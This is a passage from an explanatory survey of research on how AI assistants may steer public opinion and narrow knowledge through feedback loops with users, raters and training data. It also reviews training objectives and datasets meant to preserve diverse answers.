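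### When an assistant edits what people post

Assistants also reach people who never use them, through text that others write with their help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn arguments into social media posts or to improve existing posts, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning. They used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the scores before and after editing.

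Even when a post stayed on the same side, the edits tended to move its score in one direction. On Twitter posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved the scores toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The topics included feminism, abortion, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A party preference wouldn't explain a shift in favour of both politicians, so part of the effect may be a tendency to write positively. Models from other companies showed largely similar patterns.

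A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict how it will edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between opinions and edits was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to make people's posts less favourable. This evidence concerns ordinary models, but it measures changes in text rather than changes in belief. A reader may recognize the enthusiastic tone of an AI-polished post and discount it.

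Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to study what would happen if readers didn't discount it. They started from Friedkin and Johnsen's standard model of opinion change, in which each person repeatedly averages her original opinion with the opinions she sees around her. Her new opinion is

x(t + 1) = λ · x(0) + (1 − λ) · (average opinion she sees)

where x(0) is her original opinion and λ is her stubbornness, the weight she gives it. The researchers put an AI between the people, so that each opinion x appears to others as

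f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

This moves every opinion part of the way toward ν, the position that the AI leaves unchanged. A smaller m means a stronger pull.

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100, the average is 45, ν is 70, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 70, so m is 0.9. The average post then shows an opinion of 47.5, which is 2.5 points above the actual average. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 47.5 = 46.75. In the next round, people write from their new opinions, the AI again moves each post toward 70, and the average opinion reaches 47.9. It eventually settles at about 49.7, a total shift of 4.7 points, which is almost twice the initial 2.5-point bias.

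In general, if everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the final shift is the one-time bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the factor is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. If people give their original opinions a weight of only 0.1, the factor is 4.7 and the average ends near 57, on the other side of the midpoint. If the weight is 0.5, the factor is 0.9, so the shift is slightly smaller than the original bias. The AI therefore doesn't always amplify a bias, and the result depends heavily on how much weight people give their original opinions.

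The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the editing patterns they had measured in Gemma. They invented the users' opinions and stubbornness. When 60 percent of the simulated users had the AI edit everything they posted, the long-run shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-time bias. It was largest where opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority. Real people don't use AI for every post, and they get information from outside the network.

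*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, using language models for both the people and the assistant. A neutral assistant changed opinions more in groups of similar people, perhaps because such groups otherwise hear mostly their own views. When an assistant took a side, giving it a profile of the user increased its influence. The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test, because simulated people may be easier or harder to influence than real ones.

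A slant can also come from a company's instructions rather than a model's training. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X in which Grok adds context to a post. They gave it 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, and collected 1,170 statements. Grok's statements supported a post's stance about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion. Most of this gap came from one line in X's instructions, which called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the researchers found no significant bias. Grok 4 had no such instructions in DeliberationBench, and it influenced people much as its competitors did.

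### When everyone moves toward the truth

Whether a common shift is good depends partly on whether the question has a right answer. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, ran an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how far they believed eight false and four true statements about immigration, inflation, fuel and overpopulation. They then saw other people's answers and could change their own.

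In the control group, each person saw answers from three other people. In the treatment group, each person saw answers from two other people and a bot, which tailored its argument to that person's preferred news sources and style of reasoning. On a five-point scale, people who saw the bot's answers moved 0.35 points toward the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. Each statement was either true or false, so people who moved toward the truth on a statement all moved in the same direction, which in this case was desirable.

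The bot reliably pushed people toward the truth because the researchers had told it which statements were true. This makes it similar to the models that had an assigned position, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary assistant would correct people as reliably. The experiment also had no comparison group whose bot lacked personal information, so it can't show how much the personalization helped.

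Proma and colleagues report that the effect spread to the people participants chose to follow. Seventy percent of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, and the humans they followed also held more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed. This comparison probably overstates how differently the two groups chose. The researchers excluded the most accurate source each participant followed. This was usually the bot in the treatment group but always a human in the control group, so excluding it made the humans the control group followed look less accurate. The people available to the treatment group were also more accurate, because the bots had already corrected many of them.

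A developer who tried to prevent every common shift would also prevent corrections like these. But the question about income inequality has no established answer, so we can judge only whether users heard good reasons and the main objections. An assistant that presents both today can still be wrong about something later, and other companies' assistants may make the same mistake.

### From one conversation to public opinion

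A shift has to outlast the experiment to show up in public opinion. Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation, and the experiments with biased suggestions also covered only short-term effects. Some changes may last longer. Wu and colleagues cite work by Costello and others in which a chatbot's tailored counterarguments helped people reject conspiracy theories, and according to that work's title, the reduction in belief was durable. But that chatbot was used to persuade people, so the result may not apply to casual conversations.

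Repeated conversations could make up for some fading. Suppose a weekly conversation raises a person's support for a policy by half a point, and a fixed share of the accumulated effect remains until the next conversation. If 10 percent remains, her support just after each conversation settles about 0.56 points above where it began. If 80 percent remains, it settles 2.5 points above. Both figures assume that she finds the same arguments just as convincing every week, which is unlikely.

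*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which a biased AI's influence on people's judgments of emotion grew over repeated rounds. Participants, who believed the AI was another person, answered "more sad" 50.5 percent of the time in the first block of trials and 55.3 percent in the last. Political opinions may be harder to move, because people have more reasons for them and hear them challenged more often.

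Many people now use chatbots enough, and trust them enough, for such influence to be possible. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Nearly 93 percent had used a chatbot, and 73 percent of those used one at least weekly. Sixty-three percent of respondents trusted chatbots' information about elections at least somewhat, though only 16 percent trusted it very much. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television or social media, but less than experts, online search, or friends and family.

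These numbers probably exaggerate exposure. The participants came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and 89 percent rated their digital skills as good or very good. About 68 percent of the whole sample used a chatbot weekly, whereas Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that found 35 percent. Most use was also practical. Only a quarter of weekly users had deep conversations with a chatbot at least occasionally, on topics such as politics, religion, morality and music.

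An assistant can shift opinion on a policy only among people who encounter the subject through it. Suppose 35 percent of adults use an assistant weekly, one in 20 of them discusses a particular policy with it in a given month, and the conversation moves each of those people half a point in the same direction on a scale of 0 to 10. If half the effect survives to the end of the month, the national average moves by 0.35 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.004 points. A poll of 1,000 people with a standard deviation of 3 points has a standard error of about 0.095, more than 20 times the size of that shift.

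If every weekly user encountered the same slant, perhaps because the assistant edited or summarized what they read, the shift would be 20 times larger, at nearly 0.09 points. A single poll would probably still miss it, but it could matter in a close vote. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change the outcome of an election. His figure illustrates how few votes it might take and isn't a measured effect, and a person whose view on fracking shifts a little may still vote for the same candidate.

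Real life also contains opposing influences that experiments leave out. After talking to an assistant, a voter may see a campaign advertisement, argue with her brother or read that her party opposes the proposal. These could erase the assistant's effect on her views, or she could persuade her brother, who might pass her new view on to others. A survey that found assistant users more supportive of a policy than everyone else wouldn't show that assistants caused the difference, because the two groups already differ in age, education and politics. Randomly assigning people to two versions of an assistant would be more informative, especially if the experiment lasted several months and the polling continued afterwards.

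## Can new preference data correct a drift in the raters themselves?

If assistants change what people believe, they may also change what raters prefer. New preference data can correct a model that has drifted from its raters' preferences. But if those preferences have shifted along with the model, the new data will reflect only the raters' new preferences.

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer to the question about inequality that argues for the minimum wage, and the rest prefer one that argues for education. The reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, so the trained assistant recommends the minimum wage 69 percent of the time. Suppose also that exposure to the assistant moves the raters' preferences a third of the way toward its mix of answers. The developer then collects new ratings and trains the next version from the same reference model.

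| Version | Raters preferring the minimum wage | Answers recommending it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 69% | 54% |
| Second | 63% | 74% | 56% |
| Third | 67% | 80% | 60% |

Agreement here is the chance that a random answer is the one a random rater prefers. The developer sees it rise from 54 to 60 percent and may conclude that training is working better. But the original raters would agree with the third version only 56 percent of the time. A larger sample of new ratings wouldn't help, because the ratings are accurate. The raters may have learned something from good arguments for the minimum wage, but their choices would look the same if they had merely got used to hearing them.

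### From answers to training data and back

Some users adopt a claim, an opinion or a phrase from an assistant's answers. They repeat it in articles and posts, which developers collect as training text for the next base model. Some of these users also work as raters, and their choices become preference data for the assistant built on that model. Its answers then reach users.

Much text already follows this path. Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 webpages. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of all pages and more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release showed significant signs of AI authorship. These signs don't prove that AI wrote any particular page.

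Kumari also describes how repetition can look like confirmation. One website tests a gadget, an AI summarizes the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide. An assistant that searches the web then finds several pages with the same verdict, all based on a single test.

Filtering out machine-written pages wouldn't solve this. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, although its substance came from the model.

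### When does a group settle on a false belief?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model the loop as one AI and N − 1 people who all try to estimate the same fixed quantity. In every round, each person makes a noisy measurement and combines her measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. People don't talk to one another.

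Each estimate comes with a degree of confidence, which determines its weight. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂. A value of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight.

People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own evidence, so they count that evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone, and they count it again.

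To see when this gets out of hand, one can follow a single unit of the AI's confidence. It adds λ₂ units to the confidence of each of the N − 1 people, and the AI then takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of them. After one round trip, the original unit has become (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false value whenever

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product of the group size and the two trust values is 4, so confidence quadruples on every round trip. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence, and the errors in the early measurements become permanent. With trust of 0.05 in each direction, the product is 0.25, so the repeated confidence shrinks on each round trip and the group converges on the truth. In the reported numerical tests, all 15 runs converged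 on a false value when the product was 1.1, while the runs at 0.9 moved toward the truth.

"False" here means only that the final value isn't exactly right. If a group locked in the average of 100 independent measurements, each typically off by ten points, that average would typically be off by about one point. The error would be larger if the early measurements shared a bias, or if the true value later changed and the group could no longer respond.

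The condition may also be harder to meet than it looks. With a million users, tiny amounts of trust seem to be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI divided its trust equally, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂, and the group would lock in a false value only if people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

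The researchers also simulated the loop in text, with GPT-4.1 Nano playing 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulation covered four topics from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring sooner. The authority drew on the group's beliefs, and the simulated people revised their own after hearing from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and gathered around 0.9. Opinions on each of the four topics ended near either 0.1 or 0.9.

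These extreme endings are weak evidence about real people. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance. The same model also played every part, so its leanings may have pushed them all to one side.

### Did new versions of GPT narrow what users wrote?

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that seemed automated. Another language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts such as "prenatal checkup" at the ends of its branches and broad groups near the root. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent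 of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The diversity measure takes two random concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest group in the tree that contains both. If the tree had a million concepts and this group always contained a thousand, the score would be log 1,000 / log 1,000,000, or 0.5. The score is 1 if only the whole tree contains both concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. Unlike entropy, the measure counts related concepts as more alike than unrelated ones.

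Over the year, value-laden messages to GPT-4 became less diverse, while those to GPT-3.5 Turbo became more diverse. The researchers examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of one of these models. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. The paper describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", though this test measures a change in the slope, not an immediate fall.

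On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates. Other measures broadly showed the same turn at two of them. At the other date, the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, only two of six measures showed a significant downward turn, and one pointed upward.

A changing user base could produce the same pattern, for example if people with unusual interests left the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed individuals among the most active 1 percent of users. They controlled for each user's identity, the date, language, conversation length, how far through their time on the site each user was, and a gap of several months in the GPT-4 data. Updates were still associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, based on 181 users, the p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

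A change in how people used the models is harder to rule out. They may have started to use GPT-4 for some tasks and the cheaper model for others, which the researchers accept as a partial explanation for the opposite trends. Competitors' releases didn't coincide with the updates, so they are less likely to have caused the bends.

The new versions could also have changed users' messages without a feedback loop. Suppose an updated model answers political questions more fully, so people ask fewer follow-up questions. The concepts in their messages would become less varied even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. WildChat shows when the versions changed but not what they learned or from whom. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments, or that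 outside researchers alter chatbots' answers with a browser extension.

### Knowledge collapse

A loop can also narrow what people know without anyone adopting a false belief. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models knowledge as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, people choose between a full-price sample from the whole curve and a cheaper AI sample with the tails cut off, and their combined samples form public knowledge. If the curve were normal, people who relied on the AI would miss about 5 percent of it when the cutoff was two standard deviations from the mean, and about 32 percent when it was one.

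When the AI sample costs as much as the full one, public knowledge converges to the true curve. With the default settings, a 20 percent discount on the AI sample leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth after 100 rounds than no discount does. The exact factor is weak evidence about the real world, because Peterson chose the curve, the cut-off and the prices.

The model also includes an incentive that works against collapse. As people neglect rare knowledge, finding it becomes more rewarding, so some people will make the full effort to look for it. That prevents collapse only if people know what they are missing. Those who have seen only the middle of the distribution may conclude that the tails contain nothing of value, and each generation may mistake the narrower range it inherited for all there is to know.

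In a newer model, from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), AI can do harm because its advice is good. The model assumes that good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. A farmer who works out when to sow her field also adds a little to what all farmers know. If an AI tells her when to sow, she saves the effort, but the community loses her contribution. When advice is accurate enough and people cut their own effort readily enough, general knowledge can eventually vanish. Better ways of pooling what people discover always help in this model.

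*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. It also questions their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge itself.

Peterson's assumption that AI offers a narrower range of knowledge is easier to test. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests per topic, and extracted about 70 million claims. They grouped these by meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims. Every model scored below a baseline of up to 40 pages from a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search results.

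Press reports this autumn made the gap sound slightly larger. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google's. The search results were 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5's answers, which makes GPT-5 about 16 percent less varied. The researchers consider the difference a minimum, because their method probably understates the variety of search results. More varied claims aren't necessarily more accurate, and the study didn't check how many were true.

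Variety rose over three years in every model family except Qwen, whereas a simple collapse would have reduced it. A feedback loop could still exist if other improvements outweighed it. Giving models search results made their answers more varied, but that benefit could disappear if machine-written text came to dominate the web.

### What would break the loop?

Qiu and colleagues studied users, Wright and colleagues studied models, and Peterson studied a simulated public. None measured whether paid raters' preferences have changed, so drift among raters is a plausible risk but has not been established.

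Researchers can look for drift in the raters by showing today's raters pairs of responses that people judged before assistants were common. If 60 percent chose response A then and 63 percent choose it now, about 4,100 independent judgments from each period would usually be enough to detect the difference. Such a difference wouldn't show that assistants caused the change, since today's raters may differ from the earlier ones in other ways.

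Raters with little exposure to assistants could break the loop. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a person contributes to the echo only if she learns from the AI and the AI learns from her. If the AI learned only from people who didn't consult it, there would be no echo, however many other people used it. But such raters are hard to find, since only about 7 percent of the people in Enock and Margetts' online survey had never used a chatbot. Those people may hold unusual views, and they still read text that others write with assistants. Asking raters to avoid assistants for a few weeks might not be enough, since the students in Liu and colleagues' experiment still produced more similar work 30 days after they stopped using ChatGPT.

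Later assistants cannot change text written before ChatGPT, so developers can keep it in the training data to preserve rare ideas and compare new models' answers with it. But it contains no later discoveries, and using it as the standard for everything would lock in the beliefs of 2022. Drift in the raters can also still affect models through new ratings.

Standards independent of the model and its raters, such as a mathematical proof, a laboratory measurement or the outcome of a forecast, can reveal an error they share. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and others that shows why such standards matter. The simulation builds on Rogers' paradox, which holds that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copying works well only while enough people still learn for themselves. The paradox persisted when people could also copy an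 AI that tracked the population's average, but it disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves.

People can correct a drift in the raters only if they find out that an answer has failed. A study of employment after a rise in the minimum wage could correct a mistaken prediction about jobs, even if the assistant and all its raters believed it. The study couldn't settle how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for less inequality. If raters came to accept more job losses for the same reduction in inequality after years of reading assistants' answers, no measurement could show whether their new judgment was worse than the old one.

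## What data or training objective could register these effects?

No single change to training would register all of these effects. Better data and different objectives can preserve variety in an assistant's answers, but a shared shift in people's beliefs can be detected only by measuring those beliefs.

### More varied candidates

Suppose someone writes to an assistant, "I'm struggling with a loss." One grieving person would welcome a reply that draws on her faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, raters can't record that difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, investigated how often candidates leave out replies that many people would choose. (This is Lily Hong Zhang. A different Zhang led the work on asking for several responses with their probabilities.)

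The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, using nationally representative samples of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. One reply was balanced, two expressed opposite values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The analysis covered two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones. The second contrasts "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, with "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first.

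In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around the middle of both dimensions. 21 models then answered the same requests, and GPT-4o scored their answers. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular, self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people's scores were at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

Chance accounts for some of the spread among people. Each person saw about 14 requests across the two dimensions, so perhaps seven on each. On a scale of 0 to 1, someone who chose at random among the three value-coded replies would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle. The models answered every request, so chance affected their scores less. The main analysis also left out cases where people chose the ordinary Llama reply, which could make people look less satisfied with default answers than they are. Neither problem explains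 why all 21 models leaned the same way.

The remedy was to give one model a short prompt to write four responses representing diverse values. Without this prompt, four samples from a model included at least one traditional reply in 15 percent of cases and at least one survival-oriented reply in 30 percent. The prompt raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent, respectively.

Instructions to be diverse don't always work so well. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested seven models on 100 open-ended questions and found that telling them to consider diverse perspectives barely changed the range of opinions. Giving the model a one-sentence role, such as an elementary school teacher, increased variety 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple techniques. The two results are probably compatible, because Yao's models wrote each response separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model wrote all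 four together and could make each one different from the others.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the new candidates improved training. They had GPT-4o choose the candidate closest to a particular value, such as tradition, and trained models on those choices. Models trained with ordinary candidates expressed the value better than the original model in only about half of comparisons, no better than chance. Models trained with the deliberately varied candidates did so in roughly 70 to 90 percent. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows that candidates matter for training, but not that users would notice the improvement.

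The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same candidate replies for 2,582 of its prompts, so developers can see disagreement that a single rater can't reveal. Ten raters still give only a rough estimate of how the public is divided. If 60 percent of the public prefers one reply, the share in a sample of ten typically differs from that figure by about 15 percentage points. With 25 raters, the number Jiang and colleagues used for each example, it differs by about ten.

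Developers also need a different training objective, because even a perfect estimate of how people disagree wouldn't determine how a model should handle that disagreement. With a small β (the weight on the KL penalty), ordinary training would still turn a 60/40 preference between two responses into a near-certainty that the model gives the more popular one.

### Objectives that keep several answers

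Because the KL penalty's single coefficient controls both variety and closeness to the reference model, Slocum and colleagues give each its own in a method called soft preference learning, which maximizes

average reward + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −log π₀(y) over the policy's responses, so a response costs more if the reference model rarely produces it. When α equals β, the two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty. For two responses, the best policy gives each a probability proportional to

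π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

where p is the share of raters who prefer it. With α at 1 and an evenly split reference model, the assistant's answers match the raters' preferences.

An ordinary KL penalty with β at 1 can also reproduce a division of opinion, but it preserves the reference model's faults too. In the earlier example of a clear and a confusing explanation, it leaves 31 percent of users with the confusing one. Soft preference learning with α at 1 and β at 0.1 cuts this to 11 percent, and would still reproduce a 60/40 division of opinion if the reference model were evenly split.

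Slocum and colleagues compared soft preference learning with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often named the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, increased variety but soon produced garbled words. Soft preference learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses. It balanced variety and quality better than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. On the hardest school math problems, it needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128.

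Quality fell when α became too large, and the best results came from values between ordinary DPO and proportional representation. One likely reason is that a proportional policy also reproduces raters' mistakes, as in the example of antibiotics and influenza.

In their work on the KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward with a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It picks a good response that the reference model produces often as an anchor, then raises the reward for other good responses enough to offset their rarity. If two correct methods both earn 1 but the reference model uses one 15 times as often, the rare method needs a bonus of β · log 15, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. This is about 0.27 when β is 0.1. The best policy then uses both methods equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without a loss of quality in tests on language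 models and on a model that designs molecules.

If a model gives every good response the same probability, it favors views that can be expressed in more ways. Suppose there are 900 acceptable ways to write the case for the minimum wage and 100 ways to write the case for lower taxes. If all 1,000 are equally likely, 90 percent of users will read the case for the minimum wage.

Sinha and colleagues work with outcomes, such as the policy an answer recommends, rather than individual texts. They divide an answer's reward by the current probability of its outcome. If the assistant recommends the minimum wage 90 percent of the time and lower taxes 10 percent, and both have a reward of 1, the adjusted rewards are about 1.1 and 10. Training therefore raises the probability of the rarer recommendation until each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. However, someone has to decide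 which answers count as the same outcome. Mediocre answers also remain, because an outcome with a tenth of the best reward gets a tenth of the best outcome's probability.

These methods preserve variety, but none uses information about crowding. In the hiking example, every rater chose trail A, so a policy that represented raters proportionally would send everyone there. MARA might do better by accident. If it counted both trails as good, it would send half the hikers to each, which is nearly right for 1,000 hikers but wrong for 50.

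### Scoring several answers together

A set-level objective can value an answer for what it adds to the others. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, give each answer several scores, one for each criterion. They then draw many random sets of weights for the criteria and find the best answer under each. The set's score is the average of these best results:

R(S) = average over weights w of the highest w · r(y) in the set S

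Suppose there are two criteria for a policy on inequality, its effect on low wages and its effect on employment. Answer A scores 1 and 0, answer B scores 0 and 1, and answer C is a compromise that scores 0.6 on both. If every division of weight between the criteria is equally likely, the sets get these scores:

| Set of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| A and A | 0.50 |
| C and C | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.68 |
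| A and B | 0.75 |

C is the best single answer, but the best pair does not include it. A second copy of an answer adds nothing, so the objective favours answers that are good in different ways.

During training, the model writes three answers in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context, and all three receive the same reward, which is given to the set as a whole. On a reading test that requires combining several facts, the best of 30 answers scored 0.832 on average after this training, compared with 0.728 after ordinary reinforcement learning. In a programming test, however, ordinary training did better when each model had only one attempt, and most people who ask an assistant for advice get only one answer.

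The method also helped least on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset and the setting closest to preference tuning. The reward model had five criteria, but responses that scored well on one usually scored well on the rest. With so little to trade off, the method did no better than ordinary training at finding a high-scoring answer. And if every user received the same three answers, each person would see some variety, but the answers would not vary between people.

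GX-Chen and colleagues' work on reward uncertainty uses an objective that scores several answers together. The policy generates the answers independently, as it would for separate users, and the objective counts only the highest reward they receive from a randomly chosen reward function. They prove that if several reward functions are equally likely and each favours a different answer, the best policy gives all those answers equally often. This holds for any sample of two or more answers.

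When the reward functions aren't equally likely, the number of draws matters. Suppose each member of the public in the inequality survey is satisfied only by her own preferred policy. The objective is then the chance that at least one of n answers satisfies a randomly chosen person. Maximizing it gives these shares:

| Answers scored together | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
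|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 73% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 47% | 26% | 19% | 7% |
| 10 | 33% | 25% | 23% | 19% |

Every row uses the same survey. By changing only the number of answers scored together, a developer can remove the case for lower taxes from the answers or show it to almost a fifth of the audience.

A set-level objective could solve the hikers' problem too, if the developer supplied the number of hikers and the cost of crowding.

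Raters could also compare collections of answers instead of single ones. Slocum and colleagues did something similar by having GPT-4o-mini read four responses at a time and rate how much they disagreed. A person shown a thousand recommendations about the minimum wage would notice that three policies were missing, but couldn't tell whether reading one of the recommendations had changed anybody's opinion by half a point.

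### Matching a measured population

A developer can use survey results on many questions as a direct training target, so that the model gives each answer as often as the public does.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to match the distribution of the public's answers, using about 1,500 questions from the Pew Research Center. The error measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, for the model's answers to match the public's. Training reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't trained on.

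Results were weaker when the model had to produce its own answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. On a scale where 1 means no overlap with people's answers, the error on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. Training on these questions also damaged the model's creative ability. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that training a model to match survey answers can harm its other abilities.

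Training a model on how answers change from one kind of person to another may reduce the amount of survey data developers need. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports that this method needs up to 69 percent less real data. Models may also hold useful information that their ordinary answers don't reflect. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites research in which models estimated the spread of public opinion more accurately when asked to state it than when they answered the questions themselves.

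*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates opinions without survey answers. For each question, the system uses public statistics to build demographic groups, writes several perspectives for each group and averages the predicted answers. Across 28,763 question-country pairs, its error was 13 to 25 percent lower, depending on the model, than that of an earlier method that represents broad communities.

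Counting every group equally matched the surveys slightly better than weighting groups by size, even though larger groups contribute more people to the real result. This happened because the system's predictions tended to be worse for the larger groups, and equal weights partly compensated for this error, so the better match isn't evidence that equal weighting is fairer.

A developer first has to decide whose opinions the answers should match, because that choice can change which side has a majority. Suppose 70 percent of people support a policy in a country of 300 million, and 30 percent support it in a country of 100 million. Support is 60 percent if every person counts equally and 50 percent if the two countries count equally. If three-quarters of the assistant's users live in the smaller country, support among users would be about 40 percent.

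Matching opinion in each user's country avoids some of that problem, if the model represents every country equally well. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models matched opinion best in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Prompting in the country's language helped only modestly.

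There is one good argument for matching current opinion on contested questions, which is that it can leave average opinion unchanged. Suppose each answer converts 1 percent of the readers who disagree with it, whichever policy it recommends. Of a thousand people, 100 favour lower taxes and 900 don't. If the assistant makes the case for lower taxes to 10 percent of users, it wins over 0.9 people on average, while answers for the other policies win 0.9 people away from lower taxes. The same balance holds for the other three policies. If everyone read the case for the minimum wage instead, 4.5 people would switch to it.

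This balance depends on the answers being equally persuasive. Aiming for it also assumes that the present division of opinion is worth keeping, although the public may be wrong. If assistants have already influenced opinion, a new survey will reflect that influence, as new ratings do.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down aims that comparisons of responses leave out. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its assistant Claude, and has a crucial role in training. Anthropic writes that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and wants people to be able to correct these "before they proliferate or have a negative impact on the world".

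OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI announced an earlier revision, it wrote that the free exchange of information and perspectives is necessary for progress because AI tools are "increasingly shaping discourse", and it linked this idea to the Spec's section "Seek the truth together".

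These statements concern effects on society, which the InstructGPT labelers' form left out, but their aims are broad. A commitment to the free exchange of perspectives doesn't determine whether 10 percent of users should read the case for lower taxes, and the ability to correct a mistaken view helps only after someone has noticed the mistake.

A more specific principle could include facts that raters don't have. For example, a developer could write, "Millions of people will ask this question, so do not present one contested policy as the settled answer." Another language model could then judge whether each response followed the principle, and training could reward the ones that did. This would discourage one-sided answers without anyone detecting their effect on readers.

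But the judge would still score one response at a time, so the reward couldn't specify a mix of recommendations. The assistant could follow a principle of varying what it recommends, but Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model often give the same answer even when there is a reason for their answers to differ.

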